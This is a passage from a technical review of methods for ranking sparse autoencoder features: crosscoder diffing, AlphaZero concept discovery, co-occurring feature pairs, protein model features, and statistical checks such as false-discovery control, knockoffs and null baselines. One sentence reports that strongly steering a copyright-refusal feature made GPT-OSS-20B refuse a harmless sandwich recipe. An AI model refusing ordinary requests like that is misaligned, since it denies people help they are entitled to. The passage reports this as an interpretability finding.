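To compare decoder directions between models with different architectures, we need a map from one model's activations to the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use such a map to test whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model.

They first trained a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that reserves some features for each model. Of its 131,072 features, 5% could contribute only to Llama's reconstruction and 5% only to Qwen's. These roughly 6,550 features per model would be exclusive even if the two models were identical, so their number doesn't measure how much the models differ. The norm difference can't rank them, because it takes its extreme value for all of them.

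The exclusivity score is independent of the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from each model's activations to the other's and used it to convert a feature's decoder direction. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the converted one, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, ignoring differences in strength and coherence, and the score is

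$$\text{exclusivity}=6-\text{similarity}$$

If a feature makes Llama talk about cooking and the converted direction makes Qwen do the same, the similarity is 5 and the exclusivity is 1. If Qwen shows no such effect, the exclusivity is 5. The scoring covered only features with a good label and a clear steering effect in their own model, because a feature with no effect in either model would otherwise look exclusive.

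Compared with the features that an ordinary crosscoder assigned most strongly to one model, more of the reserved features scored 5 and far fewer scored 1. Shared features scored about the same in both designs. On artificial data with known answers, reserving features recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones.

A feature can also score high because the map is inaccurate. Training minimises the map's average error over many tokens, so rarely active directions have little influence on it. A rare feature may fail to transfer only because the map is inaccurate in its direction, and the score would then depend on firing rate even though it seems not to. The published formula also adds the map's constant term to every converted direction. This constant cancels out of the difference between two activation vectors, so adding it to a steering direction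 would distort all the transfers in the same way. Transferring features that both models clearly share, at several firing rates, would show how serious these problems are.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features their crosscoder assigned to one model don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. They used labels to pick out potentially concerning features and found several with clear effects. One in Qwen controls whether the model follows the Chinese government's line on sensitive topics, and one in Llama makes the model assert American superiority. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Steering strongly with this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly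 sandwich.

All of these features had the maximum exclusivity score. Qwen has a direction for following the Chinese government's line, and the linear map finds no direction in Llama with the same effect. Llama may still have a concept of the government's positions, because, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, the score concerns the representation.

The list also depends on the training run. Across five crosscoders that differed in seed or number of reserved features, the broad feature for the Chinese government's line appeared in all five, and the one for American superiority appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

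## Ranking by novelty to people

We can compare a feature directly with the features of another dictionary, but no such dictionary exists for human knowledge. A score for novelty to people therefore needs a stand-in, such as games that people have played, an annotated database, existing labels or expert ratings. Every stand-in leaves out some of what people know, so some familiar features will score as new.

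### Chess concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may use ideas that people have missed. The researchers found concept vectors by optimisation instead of training an SAE, but they also had a long list to sort. Their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

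They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. This favours concepts that the program learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the activation vector after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the one after $t$ moves of an inferior line. The concept vector $v$ is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

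$$v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every }t$$

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong along the line AlphaZero chooses as along the ones it rejects. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. In practice it needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

To score novelty, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmaster games and on positions from its own games. For each set, they calculated perpendicular directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ that span the resulting activation vectors. The score is the squared error in rebuilding $v$ from $k$ human directions minus the squared error in rebuilding it from $k$ AlphaZero directions:

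$$\min_\beta\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,u_i^{\text{human}}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_\gamma\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Suppose human games span axes 1 and 2, while AlphaZero's games span axes 1 and 3. The human directions can't produce the 2 on the third axis of $v=(1,0,2)$, so their error is $2^2=4$. AlphaZero's directions rebuild $v$ exactly, so the score is $4-0=4$. Doubling $v$ would raise the score to 16, so the score can only rank vectors of equal length. Schut and colleagues use only its sign, and keep a concept if the score is positive for every $k$ they try.

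In the same example, the vector $(1,1,0)$ scores −1 because human games span both of its axes. It would get this score even if no player had ever combined the two ideas. The score can therefore miss new combinations of familiar ideas, although Schut and colleagues describe many of the concepts they found as such combinations.

The score can also overstate novelty. It measures whether human games produce a direction inside AlphaZero's network, but players may know an idea without playing it. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, while AlphaZero tries to play the best move. A plan that grandmasters know but consider impractical could therefore look new.

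A second filter tests whether a concept is teachable. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the current version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. The researchers train it on some of these positions, test it on others, and compare the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, the students learned considerably more from the concept's positions.

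The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 concepts, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both. The novelty score removed such a small share either because the earlier steps had already removed most of the familiar concepts or because the score is lenient. Scoring concepts that players have long had names for, such as control of space, would help to tell which.

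Later work on a different chess model suggests that late layers are a sensible place to look for concepts new to people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may only store the human concepts in a form that is harder to read, so the drop doesn't establish that new concepts have replaced them.

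### A test on four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The players received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

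| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is too small to fit their own counts. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven, which is still more than chance would usually produce.

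The study's lack of a control group is the harder problem. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to expect counterintuitive moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. Their test on the computer student included a comparison with random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions before solving the same final puzzles would have provided the same comparison for people.

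The results suggest that top players can learn to agree with AlphaZero more often after studying about a dozen examples, but they don't show whether this comes from learning a particular concept or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Improvement doesn't show that a concept was new to the players, because players also improve by practising things they already know, and grandmaster 4 found six of AlphaZero's 16 moves before any teaching.

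The players' comments are better evidence of novelty. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. Without that weakness, a later queen sacrifice would fail and White would be losing. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, but players rarely sacrifice a queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". These are the opinions of four people who knew that the moves came from AlphaZero, but few people are better placed to judge.

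### Surprising pairs of features

Sometimes the features are familiar and only their combination is new. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that often fire in the same documents although their labels have little to do with each other. If the features fire in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the documents, and both fire in a share $p_{ij}$, the normalised pointwise mutual information is

$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{\log\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

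Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they only ever fire together. Jiang and colleagues also measure how similar the two features' labels are by comparing the labels' text embeddings, which lets them remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". On real data, they used pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

Suppose that in 1,000 documents a feature for Croatian text fires in 12, a feature for emojis fires in 20, and both fire in 10. If the two features were independent, both would fire in 0.24 documents on average. The observed rate is therefore $0.01/(0.012\times0.02)=41.7$ times the expected rate. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 3.73, and dividing by $-\log 0.01=4.61$ gives a normalized pointwise mutual information of 0.81.

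Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a similar case. To 990 ordinary texts they added ten artificial ones with planted correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang. The feature pairs for these correlations stood out with high NPMI and dissimilar labels. A language model that read the texts directly found the correlations in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

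In internet comments, the method linked offensive language with race, gender and religion. In a general text collection, it linked question-and-answer formats with software because of posts from the StackExchange forums. In the training data of the open model Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that mathematics prompts in a special format appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned to produce the phrase for such prompts.

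The score is unstable for rare features. The table gives more invented pairs in a collection of 1,000 documents.

| First feature fires in | Second fires in | Both fire in | NPMI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 20 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the first and third rows, each feature shares half of its documents with the other, but the rare pair scores twice as high. Removing a single document would drop the rare pair's score to the minimum of −1. Suppose 5,000 features each fire in one random document. They form about 12.5 million pairs, of which about 12,500 will share a document by chance and get a perfect score. The label filter won't remove them, because two random features usually have unrelated labels. Requiring at least five shared documents would remove nearly all of these chance pairs and keep the Croatian example, but it would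 also remove any correlation that occurs in only three or four documents.

Label similarity stands in for human knowledge here, so wrong labels also create surprises. If two features both detect recipes but one is labelled "numbered lists", the pair will look like a discovery. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for the features in each pair and had a language model mark which texts had the labelled properties. These marks were generally more strongly correlated than those for pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model.

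### Features that match no biological annotation

Biology has large databases in which curators record what each part of a protein does. Protein language models read amino acids as tokens, so researchers can check where a feature fires against these records. A feature without a match might represent something that biologists haven't discovered.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer of the small protein model ESM-2. They compared the features with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and structural motifs. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.5. Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a concept. As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Those features matched individual amino acids but none of the more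 complex concepts.

The share of features without a matching annotation depends heavily on the matching rule. One feature fires on two fixed positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, a type of protein region. It never fires outside these domains, but each is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covers only 1.1% of their amino acids. Its ordinary F1 score would be 0.02, and it would count as unannotated. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it, which raises the recall to 100% and the F1 score to 1.

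It also depends on who annotates the features. *RumiFold* (2026) compared 16,384 features of another protein model with more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts and could label 13.7% of the active ones, versus 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect one protein family or domain. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of the same size in which GPT-5 agents had described every feature. The paper's 11 listed categories cover 16,113 features, so at most 271 could be marked as unknown. The dictionaries differ, but the labelling method probably explains most of the gap between 14% and nearly 100%.

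A missing annotation often means only that nobody has added it to the database. One of Simon and Zou's features fires on a known motif, the Nudix box. Swiss-Prot lists the motif for all but one of the proteins on which the feature fires strongly, and another database, InterPro, confirms that the remaining protein has it too. A second feature detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but that has no Swiss-Prot annotation. Some databases are also very small. The main collection of short functional motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, so absence from it is very weak evidence of novelty.

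Other cases may be new, but no experiment has confirmed them or ruled them out. Simon and Zou used one feature to propose unannotated binding sites in bacterial enzymes, and they say these proposals need validation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features that are more active in heat-stable nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Experts interpreted the features by hand. Some fire on parts already known to stabilise the molecule, and others on residues that nobody had characterised, which remain candidates. *Genome-Factory* (2025) provides an SAE tool for DNA models and describes it as a first step rather than a validated tool for biological discovery.

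A study of prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, gives a rough idea of how many unannotated candidates hold up under expert review. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers built on DNA models over 80 bacterial genomes and found 305 regions that looked like prophages but were missing from the reference annotations. They reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 (about 7%) to be likely prophages and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others had only weak signs of viral origin or were other mobile DNA that resembles prophages. The 7% figure may be too high for unmatched SAE features, because these candidates came from classifiers for a known category, which is easier to check than an unknown one.

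Concentrating on annotated features gives a misleading picture of the rest. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, ablated features one at a time in models of gene activity and recorded which later features changed. When he ablated features chosen for their annotations, 51% to 69% of the linked pairs shared a biological term. When he ablated 20 random features, 22% to 26% did, which was still 2.5 to 3.1 times the chance level.

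### How a familiar label can hide a new concept

A language model that labels features can only name what it has words for. Suppose a feature fires in 50 replies that all flatter the user in a way nobody has described before. The chatbot also praises the user's question in 40 of these replies and in 10 others. The label "praises the user's question" then has a precision and a recall of 80%, so it passes a test that requires an F1 score of 0.5. The 10 replies where the feature fires without such praise would show what is new about it, but the test counts them as errors. The feature would rank near the bottom for novelty because its label describes something everyone knows.

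The risk is greater if the labeller sees existing annotations. Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Swiss-Prot information on each example protein when it wrote the labels, and again when it used them to predict how strongly a feature would fire on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, so the labels are useful, but a feature for something absent from Swiss-Prot would probably still be described in Swiss-Prot's terms. In the ESMC dictionary, nearly every feature has a familiar category, so any feature for an undescribed pattern is hard to find.

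*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much a judge relies on what is easy to recognise. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given four stretches of protein on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded in 34.3% of trials, against 20% for guessing. A rule that used only the amino acids on which the feature fired succeeded in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed the judge's test also passed with this rule. The prompt told the judge to start with the amino acids, which may have contributed to this overlap. A feature that responds to a shape or function shared by different amino acids could easily fail such a test and look like noise.

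The labels showed a similar pattern. For the 17 features that passed, every claim about the type of amino acid was correct, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its biological context were. The confirmed claims included some about zinc-binding sites, which biologists already understood well. The study suggests that claims beyond existing annotations may require laboratory experiments.

An outside researcher, the biophysicist James Fraser, raised the same worry about an MIT study in which Claude annotated protein features. He said "We've got AI interpreting AI" and doubted that anyone could easily tell what the features reveal (Lius, *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*).

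Schut and colleagues avoided labels because, they argue, any description in words will resemble existing concepts, and a truly new concept may need a new word. Showing examples to experts avoids this problem, but it is slow, and each grandmaster had time for only three or four concepts. A quicker precaution is to read the examples that a label fails to explain. If those examples share some other property, the feature deserves a closer look even if its label scores well.

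### Are SAEs better at discovery than at known tasks?

Peng and colleagues argue that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why SAEs have done badly in some evaluations and well in others. The poor results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept beforehand, then uses the SAE to detect it or steer the model towards it.

Besides the 113 classification tasks, the evidence on known concepts comes from an evaluation with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAE features did, including a language model that was just asked whether the concept was present. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better for steering. Peng and colleagues expect this, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. A classifier that already has a target therefore gains nothing from the reconstruction. But an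 SAE's dictionary provides a list of possible answers, which the raw activations don't.

One of their two main examples of successful discovery is HypotheSAEs, which produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting, topic models, or the same method without an SAE. The other is Anthropic's work on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. Right after the first line, which ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers didn't have to think of rabbits beforehand to find this, and interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

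Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. Once a feature suggests a concept, researchers can mark the concept in the data directly and test it without the feature. This test catches false leads, but it can't recover a concept that ranked too low for anyone to test.

Peng and colleagues discuss two objections to their division between using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and using them to work with known ones. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as stopping a model from flattering its users, in which case success at discovery is a poor reason to invest in SAEs. Others think the division is too sharp, because better methods, such as Arad and colleagues' filtering by output score, are improving SAEs on known concepts too. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become useful for both.

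The evidence on the two sides is also uneven. The negative results come from comparing several methods on hundreds of concepts, while the couplet is a single case, with no count of how often similar searches found nothing. HypotheSAEs was also compared with other methods, so it is the stronger of the two examples. But learning something from an SAE doesn't make the concept involved new to people. For example, a researcher can learn from an SAE that headlines expressing surprise may get more clicks, but people already know what surprise is.

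## Testing a ranking before relying on it

Any score will put some features at the top of a ranking, even if the numbers behind it are mostly noise. The first checks below need only the feature values, while the last require new runs of the model or new dictionaries. Running them in this order leaves fewer features for the later checks, which take more compute.

### Chance

Suppose we compare flattering and ordinary replies on a dictionary of 65,536 features and accept every difference with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature is equally common in both kinds of reply. About 655 features will pass even if none of them truly differs. The actual number is somewhat lower because very rare features can't pass. For example, a feature that fires in only six replies has a one-sided p-value of about 0.016 even if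 all six are flattering.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the probability of any false positive below 5% requires a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008, for each feature. A feature that never fires in ordinary replies would have to fire in at least 21 flattering ones to pass. This is too strict for most searches, where a few false leads do little harm.

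The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of false positives instead. We sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k\,q}{M}$$

and select the first $k$ features. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $k$ turns out to be 400. The cutoff is then 0.00061, and at most about 40 of the 65,536 features would fall below it by chance, which is a tenth of 400.

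The 10% limit holds on average over repeated studies, so the share of false positives in a single list can be higher. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively related. Absorption can violate this, because features that replace one another tend to be negatively correlated. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses a method without this requirement to find concepts that differ between groups of survey answers. It controls the probability of $k$ or more false positives. With $k$ set to 10 and the probability to 5%, a researcher can be 95% confident that the list contains at most nine false positives. Carlson proves that the method works in large samples even when there are far more features than texts.

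In the flattery example, all these corrections remove the full stop and the rare surname but keep the other three features, including the exclamation mark.

Several features can also pass only because they are correlated with one that matters. Model-X knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond the others. For each feature, we generate an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but doesn't depend on the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the real features and the knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff, the test statistic is

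$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a feature that adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every feature with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to look for features related to sentiment in the small model Pythia-70M. The texts were 4,096 sentences from positive and negative film reviews. The SAE had 32,768 features, but the method needs more texts than features to estimate the correlations, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features (25%) passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had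 a statistic of −0.158 or lower.

The test can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature also fails if other features carry the same information, or if 4,096 sentences are too few to detect its contribution. Some informative features do seem to have failed. The statistic was positive for 332 features and negative or zero for 180. Uninformative features should split about evenly, so the surplus of 152 is a rough minimum for the number of informative ones.

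The 10% limit is only approximate here. Feature values are never negative and often exactly zero, while these knockoffs come from a normal distribution, so the regression could favour the real features for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Preselecting by average activation also lets firing rate influence the ranking again. Seven of the ten features with the highest statistics fire on more than half of the sentences, and a feature as rare as D might never enter the test.

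### Scores on held-out text

These corrections limit how many selected features are false, but they leave the scores of the selected features too high. Features reach the top partly through luck, and the same luck inflates their scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of this effect for someone who picks the best of $K$ candidate changes to a language model system, and the same formula applies to features. On average, the measured score of the best candidate exceeds its true score by

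$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 features, $\kappa_K$ is about 3.24. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and half of their variance is noise, the top feature's measured effect will be about 3.2 points above the average, but its real effect will be only about 1.6 points above it.

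Selection can reverse the sign of a measured effect. Suppose ablating a feature truly lowers an output by 1 point, the measurement has a standard error of 1 point, and we keep the feature only if the measured effect is positive. Across the measurements that lead us to keep it, the effect averages about +0.5 points.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, found it largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. Near-ties are normal among tens of thousands of features. Some of the statistical corrections it tested made the winner look worse than it was. If there is enough text, it is simpler to choose features using one part and recalculate their scores on another. Guo and colleagues did this with 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. Prompts built from the same template should all go into the same part, because near-copies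 in both parts would make the second test too easy to pass.

A feature fails this check if its new score is no better than that of features that weren't selected. A small held-out sample can't show whether a feature passes or fails. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) reanalysed a clinical trial and rechecked the selected variables on 259 held-out patients. Only one variable had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and every other estimate was less than half the smallest effect the sample could reliably detect. Feature D would fire in only about eight of 259 replies from the flattery collection.

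Labels should also be tested on held-out text. Existing labels often describe features badly on other kinds of text, so Carlson writes new ones from the texts under study, then tests each one on texts the labelling model hasn't seen.

### Controls with the same firing rate

Top-ranked features often fire at different rates from the rest of the dictionary. If ablating the top 50 does more damage than ablating 50 random features, the top 50 may simply fire more often. To check, we pair each top feature with a lower-ranked one that fires at nearly the same rate. Zero-ablation changes nothing when a feature is inactive, so any difference in damage between paired features must come from their effects when active. If ablating the top features does no more damage than ablating their partners, the ranking score has mostly measured frequency.

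Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used such pairs to study whether the most active features have worse labels. They rank features by dominance, which is a feature's share of all feature activation on a token, averaged over tokens:

$$\bar\rho_i=\operatorname{mean}_x\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

One test of a feature's label gives a language model the label and three texts on which the feature fires weakly, moderately and strongly. The model has to order the texts by how strongly the feature fires, and guessing succeeds one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ordered the texts correctly in 61.8% of cases for the most dominant quarter of features and in 64.1% for the rest.

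Dominant features also fire more often, which could explain the difference. Zhang and Wang therefore paired each dominant feature with the less dominant feature closest to it in firing frequency, measured as a percentile within the same SAE. The table shows the results for three limits on the gap between the two percentiles. These results come from a somewhat different set of SAEs.

| Largest gap allowed | Dominant features with a partner | Frequency gap in standard deviations | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
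|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 | −2.30 to −0.89 |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 | −2.85 to −1.16 |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 | −3.07 to −1.07 |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 | −3.67 to −1.24 |

The difference in label quality grew slightly as the features were matched more closely on frequency. It would have shrunk towards zero if frequency explained it, so frequency alone doesn't explain why dominant features have worse labels.

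Features matched on frequency can still differ in other ways. Zhang and Wang point out that dominant features might more often represent grammar or position, which could be harder to describe. Features that fire equally often can also differ in how strongly they fire. Dominance depends on both frequency and strength, so the dominant feature in a pair is probably the stronger one. An ablation study should therefore match on strength too. The result also doesn't cover the 30% of dominant features that had no partner within 10 percentile points. These are probably among the most frequent features, and so the most likely to fill the top of an activity ranking.

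The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. For three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, dominant features had worse labels in only 42% to 50% of SAEs, about what we would expect if there were no difference.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can also score well for reasons unrelated to anything the model learned. We can check how often this happens by computing the same score on a null model, a system in which training has not produced the structure we are looking for. If the null model's features score about as well, a high score is not evidence of that structure.

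In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they replaced the input to a trained model with fresh noise for every token.

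For each SAE, a language model described 100 random features and then used each description to judge which marked tokens activate the feature. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

A random network still gives every occurrence of a word a similar starting vector, so an SAE can find features for particular words, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this with the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

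$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread across tokens, is 0 for a feature that fires only on "wait" and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight different tokens. Features from random models tended to have low entropy in every layer, while in trained models entropy rose in later layers. Entropy was also high in the noise control, so it is only useful for features whose labels have already passed a test. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average explanation score can't show that SAEs find what trained models learn, but they don't conclude that SAEs miss it.

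In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary in three baselines. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds. The main experiments used 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

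The restricted-decoder baseline came close to ordinary SAEs on every measure. The explanation score is the accuracy of a language model that uses a feature's label to predict which texts activate the feature. For one common design, this score averaged 0.88 for the baseline and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Across designs, the best single feature for a known concept classified texts with an accuracy of 0.69 for the baseline and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and a test of targeted edits to facts gave 0.73 for the baseline and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

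But this baseline isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting value lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees, far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was at right angles to that starting value. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still point a feature towards a concept. The fully random versions did worse on several measures. On the editing test, those with a fixed decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 at the higher activity levels, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. On the classification test, however, a fixed random decoder matched the ordinary SAE at one activity level, where both scored 0.70.

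The version with a random encoder is the most worrying for anyone who sorts features by explanation score. About 30% of its sampled features scored above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, that would be around 22,000, enough to fill the top of any list with well-described features whose encoder directions are random. Readers can still use the explanation score to drop unreliable labels. But sorting by it favours features that are easy to describe, and both studies show that these don't have to come from anything the model or the dictionary learned.

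The comparison doesn't always turn out this way. In InterPLM, matching an annotation for a complex concept did distinguish the trained protein model from a copy with shuffled weights. Each score needs its own comparison, which should include the top of the list as well as the average.

A cheaper null keeps the trained dictionary and shuffles only the relationship under test. Li gave each feature the counterpart of another feature and measured how often such pairs passed the test of matching effects. Someone testing labels could likewise swap them among features. Li also set most of the pass marks before measuring. To beat a baseline share $q$, a result had to exceed it by

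$$\min\left\{0.1,\ \frac{1-q}{2}\right\}$$

so a baseline of 50% required more than 60%, and one of 90% required more than 95%.

### Intervening on the top features

If we want to use a ranking to change the model's behaviour, the top features should affect that behaviour more than other features. We can ablate the top feature, then the top two, the top five and so on, and plot the change in output against the number of features ablated, $k$. We should also plot a curve for $k$ random features that are active on the same texts, because comparing against inactive ones would make any ranking look good. A third curve, for features whose firing rates match those of the top features, would make the test better still.

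If the curves coincide, the ranking contains no information about effects. If they all rise steeply, the intervention may be breaking the model whichever features we choose. A curve that rises quickly and then stays flat suggests a few features account for most of the effect, although redundancy or a limit on how far the output can move may also flatten it.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared four feature rankings on OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They first used the path of the robot's arm to find recurring events, such as grasping or releasing an object. The event-aligned ranking favours features whose activation spikes or switches at these events, regardless of their average activation. The window-mean ranking uses a feature's average activation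 around the events, and the task-mean ranking its average over the whole task. The random-alive ranking samples features that fire in at least one attempt, excluding the top features of the other three rankings.

Jin and colleagues then zeroed the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time, and measured how often the simulated robot completed its task. They averaged the results, so the numbers are a comparison of the rankings at a single $k$, not a cumulative curve. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for some of the layers tested.

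| Model and layer | Success without ablation | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random-alive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5, action part, layer 5 | 96.4% | −95.6 | −96.2 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| π0.5, action part, layer 17 | 96.4% | −81.2 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

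In OpenVLA, the event-aligned ranking clearly did best. Comparing it with the window-mean and task-mean rankings is more informative than comparing it with random features, which may fire much less often. Features that change at the right moment had over four times the effect of features with high average activation. Nearly all of the drop came from the top three features, so the ranking supports a very short list.

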